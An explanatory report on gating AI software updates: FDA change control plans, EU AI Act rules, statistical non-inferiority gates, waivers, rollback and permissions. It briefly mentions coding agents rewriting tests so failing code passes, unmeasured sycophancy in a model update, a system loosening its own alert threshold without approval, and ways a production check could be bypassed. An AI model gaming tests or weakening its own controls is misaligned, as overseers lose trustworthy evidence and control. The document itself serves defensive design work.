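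Weekly promotions are too infrequent for this kind of test, since 29 planted candidates would take more than half a year even if every candidate were a fake. But practice on old candidates, which keeps an approver's skills fresh, could also serve as a test if some of the candidates were sound. The approver would get the usual summary and hour, and someone else would choose the cases. If she approves version 8 without noticing the refund errors, the team should first check whether the summary included them. If it did, and approvers keep missing such losses, the shop shouldn't count their approval as a safeguard.

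## Updates to medical AI: changes authorised in advance

The head of customer service can review a new version in an hour, but a company that sells AI software for reading X-rays may need a regulator's permission for an update, and getting it can take months. In the United States, the regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), can now authorise some updates before the company has made them, as long as each one later passes tests that the company and the FDA have agreed on.

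### A device that keeps changing

Manufacturers can often improve a model that reads medical images by retraining it on more images. They may also need to retrain it when hospitals buy new scanners, since a model trained on images from one make of scanner may do worse with another. But every retraining produces a version that FDA hasn't examined. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* describes the concern that an algorithm that keeps learning could diverge from the version FDA reviewed and stop being safe or effective.

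US law normally requires a new submission to FDA when a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This suits a device that rarely changes. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* points out that traditional approval assumes a system will not change after it is approved. A manufacturer that had to reapply after every retraining might put off improvements, leaving patients with the older version in the meantime. The problem has grown with the number of AI devices. FDA had authorised fewer than 100 in 2018 and more than 1,247 by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*.

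FDA suggested the predetermined change control plan as a solution in 2019. The manufacturer describes its future changes and how it will test them, and FDA reviews this plan together with the device. Congress explicitly authorised such plans in December 2022, although FDA had been accepting them for some time, as Al-Faruque (2026) notes in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

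### What the law and the guidance require

The 2022 law added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, as printed in the U.S. Code, a manufacturer needs no new submission for a change that is consistent with an approved plan. The device must be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a company can't get a poor device approved by promising to improve it. FDA may set performance requirements for the changes and may require the company to notify people if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

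The statute leaves the contents of a plan largely to FDA. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommended three parts, and the August 2025 edition that replaced it keeps all three. The guidance isn't binding, but a company must follow its plan once it is authorised. If the company departs from the plan and sells the device, it will generally be breaking the law, and FDA can seize the product or seek a court order.

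One hypothetical device in the 2024 guidance checks hospital patients' chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious X-rays to the front of the radiologist's queue. The manufacturer wants the device to find more misplaced tubes and to support additional X-ray machines. FDA uses letters in place of percentages, so the numbers below are invented.

Sensitivity is the share of misplaced tubes that the software detects, and specificity is the share of correctly placed tubes that it does not flag. Suppose the original version has a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 92%.

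| Part of the plan | What it contains | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change and the performance it should achieve | Retrain on images from two named X-ray machines to detect more misplaced tubes |
| Modification protocol | How the company will collect data, retrain, test and release, with acceptance criteria | Sensitivity and specificity must both be at least 90% on new test images |
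| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the changes, singly and together, and how the tests address them | The software may miss fewer tubes, but false alarms could delay other patients' X-rays |

FDA wants the description to list a small number of specific changes that the company can test. "Improve the model" would be too vague. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. Under the protocol, the people who develop the model should not have access to the test images, and those images should generally come from different hospitals than the training images.

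The acceptance criteria are part of the protocol, so the company has to choose them before it sees any results. A manager can't then loosen a limit because a test result was disappointing. FDA can also reject a plan without rejecting the device. If FDA and the company can't resolve a problem with the plan, the company can withdraw the plan and still get the device authorised.

### An update that misses its limit

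The manufacturer retrains the software and tests it on 500 X-rays with misplaced tubes and 2,000 with correctly placed ones. The new version detects 470 of the misplaced tubes, a sensitivity of 94%. It leaves alone only 1,740 of the correctly placed ones, a specificity of 87%. In a hospital where 100 of every 1,000 X-rays show a misplaced tube, the two versions would perform like this:

| Per 1,000 X-rays | Original | Retrained |
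|---|---|---|
| Misplaced tubes detected | 88 | 94 |
| Misplaced tubes missed | 12 | 6 |
| False alarms | 72 | 117 |

The plan requires a specificity of at least 90%, and the retrained version falls below that, so the company may not release it under the plan. Many doctors would still prefer this version because it misses half as many misplaced tubes, which can deliver food into a patient's lungs. However, it also raises 45 more false alarms, which push other X-rays down the queue.

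FDA recommends that every protocol commit the company to recording such a failure and not implementing the change. The exception is a failure whose cause has nothing to do with the plan. For example, if a file error corrupted a batch of test images, the company could repair the files and test again.

The company could also retrain the model and test it again, which gives a bad version more chances to pass by luck. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will avoid learning too much about a test set they use repeatedly, but it sets no limit on the number of attempts.

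No one at the company can waive the plan's limit. If the company believes six more detected tubes are worth 45 more false alarms, it can ask FDA to authorise either the retrained version or a new plan with a lower limit. Either request requires a new submission.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Accept the planned changes and the criteria | FDA |
| Retrain and test within the plan | The manufacturer |
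| Release a version that meets the criteria | The manufacturer, or its software if the plan allows automatic updates |
| Release a version that misses a criterion | FDA, after a new submission |
| Lower the specificity limit | FDA, after a new submission |
| Support a kind of scanner outside the plan | FDA, after a new submission |
| Use the software to detect another condition | FDA, after a new submission |

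The most permissive plans let software install changes automatically, with no human review. FDA says it will consider such plans, though it regards them as more complex and suggests strict boundaries. People would authorise a range of permitted versions in advance, and a version within that range could reach patients without anyone having looked at it.

Even an improvement needs a new submission if the plan doesn't cover it. In another of FDA's scenarios, a company retrains software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The new version predicts instability before it begins. That could be valuable, but the plan has no method for testing predictions, so the company can't advertise the new ability until FDA has reviewed it.

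Changing the test requires a new submission, just as changing the limit does. In a third scenario, a company changes software that recommends ventilator settings. Its plan allows the change, but the company has to use a different method from the planned one to establish the right answers. The requirement applies even if the results are good. A coding agent can rewrite a test to suit its code without new approval unless somebody builds in a similar requirement.

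The manufacturer no longer controls the pass mark under the plan, but it still runs the tests and gains from a pass, which is the weakest point in the arrangement. FDA doesn't see the results before each release, and it doesn't intend to re-examine changes made under a plan when the company later submits something else. It relies on the company's records and the threat of legal action.

### Which version to compare with

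FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the latest version and the original, so that small permitted losses don't add up. In the intensive-care example, an update may lower the false-alarm rate only if sensitivity stays within a fixed margin of the original device's.

Many manufacturers get a device authorised by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, known as the predicate. If the predicate has been changed under its manufacturer's plan, section 515C requires the comparison to use the version FDA authorised before those changes. Otherwise a company could justify its new device by comparing it with software that no regulator had examined. A changed version can serve as a predicate once FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

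*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update to Fibresolve that was made under a plan. Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The updated version had to reach the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. The protocol also required a comparison with the previous version in subgroups of patients, to confirm that the update was not unacceptably worse in any subgroup.

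### How many devices have plans

Most devices with AI lack a plan. FDA authorised 168 in 2024, and 28 of them (16.7%) had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. The share among all authorised devices is probably lower, because many reached the market before Congress passed the 2022 law.

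The count doesn't measure the quality of the plans. FDA recommends that public summaries include the planned changes, the test methods and the performance requirements, but companies may withhold trade secrets. Summaries of devices in general leave out a lot. In the same 2024 group, only 77 of the 168 gave any information about patients' sex, race or ethnicity, and only 26 gave race or ethnicity. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether a device's overall accuracy holds for every group of patients.

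### Changes in 2026

Other countries are adopting the idea. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. It advises regulators on writing their own rules and lists what a manufacturer's plan should contain. The document covers medical software in general, with or without AI, and assumes that a device's intended use stays the same, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*. Australia's regulator has also published draft guidance.

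In the United States, the August 2025 guidance was still current for AI devices in September 2026. FDA had intended to finish separate guidance on plans for other medical devices during the 2026 fiscal year (*CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*), but Medmarc reported in September that it was still a draft. FDA's priorities for the following year include final guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life and a first draft on generative AI (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

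### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also lets companies settle some changes in advance. High-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices with AI, must go through a conformity assessment before they go on sale to check that they meet the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires another assessment. But under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn is not substantial if the provider specified it at the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation.

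That documentation must describe the planned changes in detail and explain how the system will continue to comply. The Act doesn't set out a separate protocol with acceptance criteria or specify what a provider must do when a planned update fails its tests. It lets providers of some high-risk systems carry out the assessment themselves, so no outsider has to accept their planned changes, but an independent body normally takes part in assessing medical devices.

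Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Depending on the circumstances, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article does not require them to approve every output. A hospital could let software reorder thousands of X-rays without anyone confirming each move, as long as staff could overrule the order and switch the software off.

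The article does require prior approval in one case, when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate, so some of the uses where a mistake could do the most harm may be exempt.

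A second checker helps only if the two make different mistakes. If each wrongly confirms one false match in five, and their errors are independent, both will confirm only one in 25. But if both see the same blurred photograph and already know which name the system suggested, they may well make the same mistake.

None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force in July 2026 and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, including biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws regulate, including medical devices.

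### When the criteria leave something out

The American plan and Article 43(4) both replace many approvals with one. If the maker of the X-ray software retrains it every three months for three years, the FDA reviews one plan instead of 12 updates. This gives the agency time to examine the plan carefully, but a flaw in the plan's criteria affects all 12 updates.

FDA's summary of the feeding-tube plan sets a target for sensitivity and doesn't mention specificity. FDA warns that its summaries are much shorter than real plans, and elsewhere it asks manufacturers how they will prevent a gain in one measure from causing an unacceptable loss in the other. But a plan with only a sensitivity target would have allowed the retrained version, despite its 45 extra false alarms. It would even have allowed software that raised an alarm for every X-ray, because such software would detect every misplaced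 tube. The loss of specificity would go unmeasured, as sycophancy did when OpenAI updated GPT-4o.

An average can also hide a loss for a small group of patients. Suppose a later version has a specificity of 92% for most patients but only 72% for the one in 20 who have metal implants. Its overall specificity is 91%, so it passes, even though more than a quarter of correctly placed tubes in patients with implants would set off a false alarm. FDA asks manufacturers to identify the subgroups that need separate testing, but somebody has to think of implants before the company writes the plan.

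Some losses of quality appear only when people use the device. Tests on stored images can measure how often the software raises false alarms, but not whether radiologists will start to ignore it as a result. FDA asks manufacturers to consider whether such tests are enough, and it expects them to monitor safety and performance after each update. Monitoring is especially important under a plan, because complaints and accidents may be the first sign that the criteria are wrong.

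Criteria can also become outdated as hospitals change their equipment and treat different patients. FDA asks how companies will keep their test data relevant, but it doesn't recommend an expiry date for plans. An organisation that authorises its own software updates this way could easily add one. The shop could let software promote retrained versions for six months, then have the head of customer service review the criteria and any complaints about versions that met them.

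Good criteria are harder to write for generative AI, because a system that produces free text can go wrong in far more ways than one that sorts X-rays. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper, not a policy, on such devices and asked for comments. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), one idea in the paper is to assess a device's competence somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use.

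The paper also raises the possibility of monitoring the foundation model, the general-purpose model a manufacturer may have built its device on. Another company often supplies that model and can change it on its own schedule. A plan that lists only the manufacturer's changes doesn't cover the supplier's, so the manufacturer would have to keep using a fixed version of the model or test each new version before using it in the device.

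## Building a gate that refuses

US law forbids the maker of the X-ray software to release a version that misses its limits. No such law covers most software, so an organisation's own release process has to block such versions. The gate needs a fixed baseline, tests that the proposer can't change, an acceptance rule and a default decision for when evidence is missing. It also needs procedures for waivers, promotion and rollback.

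### A fixed baseline and protected tests

*RegenHarness* (Wang, Jie and colleagues, 2026) describes such a gate for a robot's harness, the software that chooses which skills the robot uses and decides when a task is finished. A program called the updater proposes changes to the harness based on records of past missions. The configuration in use is the baseline, and each candidate goes through a fixed set of tests. Some tests are ordinary tasks, and others recreate awkward situations such as outdated sensor readings, repeated requests and interrupted runs.

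A candidate replaces the baseline only if it:

- keeps the existing safety and evidence rules
- does no worse on the designated tests
- improves a measure named in advance
- has authorisation for release.

The updater has no permission to weaken these conditions, so it can't get a failed candidate approved by editing a test, as the coding agents did. The design doesn't specify who authorises a release, and a program could presumably do it. An organisation that wants a human to authorise releases would have to name a person.

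Wang, Jie and colleagues report real robot missions but no results for the updater, only a plan for evaluating it. One mission shows how a test can be faulty, and protecting such a test from edits would only preserve the fault. The robot had to travel round an 18.83-metre circuit and finish near where it began. It started about 0.23 metres from the finishing point, and the software counted any position within 0.40 metres of that point as an arrival. A test that checked only position would have passed before the robot moved, so the software also required evidence that the robot had left and come back.

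A team should therefore test the gate as well as the candidates. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, does this for a gate in an open-source system that runs AI agents. The gate has to satisfy five invariants, conditions that hold whatever the input:

1. It accepts only a verified improvement that has also passed adversarial tests.
2. The program that proposes changes can't edit the acceptance criteria.
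3. Operators can reverse any accepted change in one step.
4. Outdated tests alone are never enough for acceptance.
5. The decision depends on independently verified answers, whatever confidence the model reports.

A simplified model of the gate has only 72 possible inputs, so a program could check them all, and the invariants held for every one. Soni also built five deliberately broken gates, one for each invariant, and the program found the fault in each. Testing a checker this way is a good habit, because one that has never reported a fault may be unable to detect any. The shop could resubmit version 8 every month and confirm that its gate still refuses it.

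Soni also tried the gate on a small language model. The model's accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20% to 70% after the gate accepted a strategy the model had proposed for itself. The gate also rejected one candidate that had only become more confident and another that had become less accurate. This was a single run, and Soni doesn't give the number of questions. If there were ten, the gain was five questions. Soni acknowledges that all the results come from the project's own tests and that the exhaustive check covers the simplified logic, not the behaviour of the AI models. The check also can't show that the gate's tests measure what users need.

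### Proving that a loss is small

Suppose a team tests a candidate on 1,000 items. The candidate fails 50 that the baseline got right and gets right 40 that the baseline got wrong, so its score is one percentage point lower. The team will accept a loss of less than two points, so it needs to know whether the true loss, over all the questions users might ask, is below that margin.

A flagging gate usually tests whether the candidate is worse. If the versions were equally good, luck alone would produce at least 50 breakages among 90 changed results about 17% of the time. That is well above the usual 5% threshold, so the gate raises no flag. The test was too small to tell a real loss from bad luck, but a reader could easily take the missing flag to mean that there was no regression.

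A refusing gate can put the burden of proof on the candidate, which has to show that its loss is smaller than the margin. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. Let *b* be the share of items the candidate breaks, *r* the share it repairs, and *d* = *b* − *r* the measured loss. With *n* items, the standard error of the loss is

SE = √((*b* + *r* − *d*²)/*n*) = √((0.05 + 0.04 − 0.0001)/1,000) = 0.0095.

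The one-sided 95% upper bound on the true loss is

*d* + 1.645 × SE = 0.010 + 0.016 = 0.026.

The true loss could plausibly be as large as 2.6 points. That exceeds the margin, so the gate refuses the candidate.

With 10,000 items and the same rates, the candidate breaks 500 items and repairs 400. The standard error falls to 0.0030 and the bound to 1.5 points, so the gate accepts the candidate. The flagging gate now reports a highly significant regression, because chance alone would produce so many breakages only about once in 2,000 tests. Both results are correct because the loss is real but smaller than the margin.

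The next table shows how often each gate would pass a candidate that changes the result on about 9% of items.

| True change in score | Flagging gate, 1,000 items | Refusing gate, 1,000 items | Flagging gate, 10,000 items | Refusing gate, 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two points worse | 32% | 5% | Under 0.1% | 5% |
| One point worse | 72% | 28% | 5% | 95% |
| No change | 95% | 68% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
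| One point better | Over 99% | 94% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Less data makes the flagging gate easier to pass and the refusing gate harder to pass. With only 100 items, a candidate two points worse would go unflagged about 84% of the time, so a team that relied on flags could get more releases through by testing less.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated the same contrast with 32 groups of tasks. The candidate was safe in 31 groups, but in the other its loss slightly exceeded the margin. A rule that released a candidate unless it detected harm released this one in 99.7% of trials, while a non-inferiority test released it in 2.6%. Each of those releases would have been a small mistake, but the first rule can also miss larger losses. In a noisier example where the true loss was four times the margin,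 it would release the candidate about 56% of the time, while the non-inferiority test would do so less than 0.1% of the time.

Checking many groups doesn't require a stricter test for each one, provided the candidate has to pass in all of them. A candidate with too large a loss on refunds can get through only by passing the refund test by luck, and the chance of that is at most 5% however many other groups there are. But a good candidate also has to pass every test, so each group needs plenty of items.

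Some gates require proof of an improvement, as SAGE's paired win-loss test does. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) measured how much this helps on five collections of prediction tasks. Under a rule that accepted any higher validation score, between 12.5% and 25.6% of accepted updates were false improvements, meaning they were no better on held-out data. Among updates that had gained half a point or less, the share was 38% to 64%. The paper's own gate uses separate data to choose an update and to judge it, and accepts the update only if a lower bound on the gain exceeds a margin. At most 1.7% of the updates it accepted were false improvements. Such a rule suits changes meant only to improve quality. It would reject a candidate that was equally good at half the price, for which a non-inferiority test makes more sense.

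### Small losses that add up

With a margin of half a point, ten releases could together lose nearly five points if the gate compares each one only with the one before. With a fixed baseline, the total loss can't exceed half a point unless a test passes a bad candidate by mistake.

Medical software researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated a manufacturer whose proposed models slowly got worse. Quality consistently declined under a policy that compared each model only with the latest approved one. Policies that required each model to be acceptable compared with every earlier approved version controlled the decline.

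A fixed baseline doesn't protect improvements. If version 10 is four points better than the baseline, version 11 could lose all four points and another half point before it reached the limit. Comparing candidates with every accepted version prevents this, but takes more work as versions accumulate. It is simpler to compare them with the original and current versions, as the FDA recommends, and to raise the fixed baseline after each substantial improvement. A person should approve any change of baseline. Lowering it is especially serious because it makes an earlier loss permanent and stops the gate from reporting it.

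### Trying again until something passes

As with SAGE's test, a 5% error rate applies to a single attempt. If a bad candidate has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

The 20 attempts could be different candidates. They could also be the same candidate submitted repeatedly, if each test uses new questions or the model's answers vary from run to run. An engineer might need a year to make 20 attempts, but an automatic optimiser could make them in an afternoon.

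*ProxyGuard* (2026) includes a simulation with 20 candidates and three requirements. Separate tests passed at least one invalid candidate in 44.0% of trials. When the program picked the most promising candidate and then tested it on sealed data not used in the choice, the error rate was 3.08%. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 harmful candidates, and at least one passed in 97.5% of trials.

Besides keeping sealed data, a team can divide the permitted error among the attempts it plans to make. With 20 attempts, each test would use a threshold of 0.25% instead of 5%. Zhang and colleagues made the equivalent correction for their 100 candidates, which cut the error rate to 3.0%. The correction is practical with enough data. In the example with 10,000 items, it raises the upper bound from 1.5 points to 1.8, and the candidate still passes.

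The gate has to count the attempts itself, or a proposer could reset the count by renaming the candidate. Repairing a refused candidate also counts as a new attempt, and Zhang and colleagues require new data or a testing plan fixed in advance for it. *Regimes* (2026), which describes a self-improvement loop that accepts a chain of edits, acknowledges that reusing one held-out set for the whole chain is risky even when each edit looks like a separate decision.

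When most proposals are bad, even a small error rate can make most releases bad. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) considers 1,000 flawed candidates for every 10 good ones. A gate that wrongly passed 5% of the flawed candidates would release about 50 of them, so five out of six releases would be flawed even if all 10 good ones passed. For 99% of releases to be good, the gate could pass only about one flawed candidate in 10,000. An organisation whose software generates thousands of edits therefore needs either a much stricter test or better proposals.

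### When evidence is missing

A test server can crash, a results file can belong to an earlier version, or a candidate can fail to finish some of its tasks, so the safe default is for the gate to refuse a candidate until the evidence exists. In RegenHarness, missing or outdated evidence never counts as success. Anthropic's guidance on release gates for Claude Code describes a setting that also blocks the release if the gate program itself can't start or takes too long.

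The gate also needs a rule for unfinished items. Suppose a candidate crashes on the hardest 100 of 1,000 items and answers 820 of the others correctly. Its score is 82% if the gate counts the crashes as failures and 91% if it ignores them, so ignoring them would raise the score of a candidate that crashes on difficult work. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), which describes a small model that trains on problems it proposes for itself, counts an attempt lost to a software failure as unsolved for the version that made it.

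Some gates send uncertain results to a person. The gate in *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) estimates the risk that a candidate is worse by a meaningful amount, three points by default. It blocks the candidate if the risk is at least 80%, sends it to manual review if the risk is at least 50%, and otherwise promotes it. Manual review is a sensible response to uncertainty, but these defaults are lenient. A candidate with a 49% risk of a meaningful regression would go live without human review unless another check blocked it. Keeping the three outcomes but requiring a risk below 5% for promotion would offer more protection.

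The person who receives an uncertain case can let the refusal stand, order a larger test or sign a waiver. In the example with 1,000 items, about 1,450 more items would bring the bound below two points if the rates stayed the same. The refusal notice should give the measured loss, the margin and how to get approval, so the engineer knows what to do next.

### Waivers that end

A waiver should cover one version, one failed check and a limited period. The waiver for version 8 could look like this:

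| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Version 8, identified by a fingerprint of its files |
| Failed check | Refund error rate up by three points; the limit is one |
| Approver | Head of customer service, by name |
| Reason | Holiday backlog |
| Condition | Staff confirm every refund above £50 |
| Expiry | Six weeks after release |
| At expiry | Return to version 7 |

The name identifies who is responsible for the decision. The reason lets someone judge later whether it still applies. A holiday backlog, for example, would not justify the waiver in March. The expiry date works only if software enforces it. When the six weeks end, the release system should restore version 7 or, if version 7 is no longer safe, call an approver. Renewing the waiver should be a new decision, based on the refund errors that version 8 made.

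A version released under a waiver shouldn't become the new baseline. If version 8 did, the gate would compare version 9's refund error rate with version 8's 5%, and a rate of 6%, another point worse, would pass. The three-point loss that the waiver allowed temporarily would become permanent.

### Promotion and rollback

Many teams keep their models in a registry, a catalogue that stores each version with its test results. A label such as "production" points to the version in use, and promoting a version moves the label to it. The system in *The Frontier Must Grow* never overwrites a stored release, and it moves the label only if the label still points to the version the gate compared against. Without this check, somebody could promote version 8 while the gate was comparing version 9 with version 7, and version 9 would then replace a version it was never compared with.

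AskALCF, a support system for users of the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, keeps people in charge of promotion. An AI assistant answers users' questions. A second system identifies the causes of failures, such as a missing document, a bad search or poor instructions, and proposes repairs. Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026) say in *AskALCF* that its knowledge-writing program can draft changes to the documents the assistant relies on but can't merge them. The documents' designated owners must approve every change. No owner had completed this review when the paper came out, so the approval step remains untested.

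One proposed repair shows why a person might need to approve changes. The assistant often asked users for clarification when it already had enough information. With one model, new instructions cut answers containing such questions from 128 to 101 out of 288, but cases where the assistant should have asked and didn't rose from four to nine. An average score would have hidden this tradeoff between annoying some users and misleading others. Although good changes outnumbered bad ones by about four to one across two models, Jiang and colleagues left the decision on deployment to experts.

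Rollback moves the label back to an accepted version. RegenHarness returns to the last accepted version after a failed release, and it applies new configurations only between missions, so a robot doesn't switch rules halfway through a job. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)* recommends alarms that trigger rollback automatically when quality falls below a threshold. It also tells teams to rehearse a rollback while setting up the release process. However, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that restoring a robot's software doesn't repair an object the robot has damaged.

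### Stopping people and agents from going round the gate

Proposers and approvers need separate accounts with different permissions. A coding agent often runs under an engineer's account and can do whatever the engineer can, which may include approving its own change. If the agent has its own account, the organisation can let it submit candidates but not approve them, edit the tests or move the production label.

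For code, a protected branch can enforce this. It holds the official copy of a project, and the hosting service rejects any change that lacks the required test results and approvals. The same protection should cover the test files, the acceptance rule and the list of approvers. A model registry can work similarly if only the gate's own account is allowed to move the production label.

An approval must also apply to one exact version. Otherwise an engineer could get approval for a harmless candidate, add another change and release the result. Tying the approval to a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the files, prevents this because changing a single character changes the fingerprint. Code hosting services can likewise cancel an approval when somebody later changes the code.

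In an example from Anthropic's guidance, Claude Code works on an insurer's customer portal. It can release freely to the development environment, but a release to staging needs either a person's confirmation or an automatic run from the approved main branch. For production, a script looks up a change ticket and blocks the release unless the ticket is approved for that exact version. The script works only if the agent can't write to the ticket records. Administrators keep the production version of the script in a folder that engineers can't edit, along with settings they can't switch off.

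The example still has gaps, several of which Anthropic describes. The script identifies an environment by its server's name, so a production server named as a development server could bypass the check. An engineer can also influence the script by changing the environment it runs in. Anthropic therefore recommends that the production server check the ticket too. The script accepts any approver named on the ticket without comparing that name with the proposer's, so the ticket system has to prevent people from approving their own changes. The script doesn't check the approval date either, so an old ticket could authorise a version that the organisation has since found to be unsafe.

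The gate's own settings will sometimes need to change. In Soni's system, software may make a policy stricter after tests, but only a person can make it looser, and a fixed comparison determines whether a change tightens or loosens the policy. In one demonstration, the system lowered its threshold for notifying people from a risk score of 0.80 to 0.59 without human approval. The rule keeps software from weakening its own controls, but stricter isn't always safer, as the hospitals' drug alerts showed. Someone should therefore regularly review whether the accumulated restrictions still make sense.

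### Noisy tests and blocked improvements

A strict gate refuses some good candidates. In the earlier table, a candidate exactly as good as the baseline fails 32% of the time with 1,000 items. A smaller margin raises that failure rate. To show that a loss is below half a point, the team would need about 9,700 items even if the candidate's repairs balanced its breakages.

Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained small models to recognise handwritten digits. In one experiment, their candidates raised average accuracy from 94.8% to roughly 95.5%, but the gate refused every one. It had only 35 to 37 test images of each digit and used a cautious bound whose only assumption about the scores is their range. By that formula, a candidate would have needed to gain about 38 points on each digit to pass, which was impossible with a baseline already near 95%. The same bound would put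 the possible loss in the 10,000-item example at 3.4 points instead of 1.5. To avoid building a gate that nothing can pass, a team should work out in advance how likely a good candidate is to pass.

Noise also comes from the models themselves. Jiang and colleagues made an edit to AskALCF's diagnostic system that shouldn't have changed its meaning, and ran it twice. Of 171 diagnoses, 9 changed in one run and 11 in the other, with only two changing in both. At that rate, a test of 1,000 items would show 53 to 64 changed results with no real difference between the versions. A team can measure its own noise by testing the baseline against itself, and reduce it by running each item several times and averaging the results.

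Jiang and colleagues used these neutral runs to judge real changes. Before each trial, they named the cases that should improve and the cases that should stay the same, and they accepted a change only if both predictions held. Four of the 16 trial runs were for reference. The other 12 tested proposed changes, and they accepted three. Those three raised agreement with human experts from 108 to 123 of 150 cases. On the 52 cases not used to design the changes, agreement rose from 35 to 40. Even if the changes fixed five of those cases and broke none, luck would produce that result about 3% of the time, so it is encouraging but not conclusive. Most of the reference answers also came from a single expert.

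AWS suggests starting with thresholds close to the baseline's current performance and tightening them as the agent builds a good record. This avoids blocking everything in the first week. But the first thresholds may accept too much, so the team should release early versions to few users and set a date to review the thresholds.

### Urgent fixes and routine waivers

Suppose version 7 leaks customers' addresses, as in the earlier case, and the full test of a repair takes two days. The quickest safe response may be to switch off the leaking feature or return to a version without the fault. If neither is possible, an on-call approver can sign a 48-hour waiver after a short test of the repair and the most important refund cases. The full test can run while the repaired version is live. If the full test fails, the approver has to decide again before the waiver expires.

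The emergency route should go through the same gate and leave the same record. If a separate route skips the gate, people will use it for changes that are merely late. The organisation also needs a named deputy, because leaving a change blocked until someone returns from holiday can prolong the harm. Anthropic recommends tracking how long changes wait at each gate, together with how many violations reach production. Either figure alone can mislead, since there may be no wait at a gate where every change is approved.

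If approvers often waive refusals, the gate in effect only flags problems. When a gate refuses 50 candidates a year and approvers waive 45 of those refusals, people will learn to treat a refusal as a form to fill in. The organisation should count the waivers for each check and track how the waived versions perform. If most of them work well, the margin is probably too small or the test too noisy, and someone with no stake in the next release should openly correct the margin or the test. If they cause the losses that the gate predicted, the check was right and the approvers were too lenient.

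Limiting the total loss under waivers at any one time also helps. Three approvers may each waive a one-point loss that looks small, but all three losses could affect the same customers. The shop could let one person waive up to two points in total and require a second approver beyond that. The second approver should see the new request and every waiver still in force.
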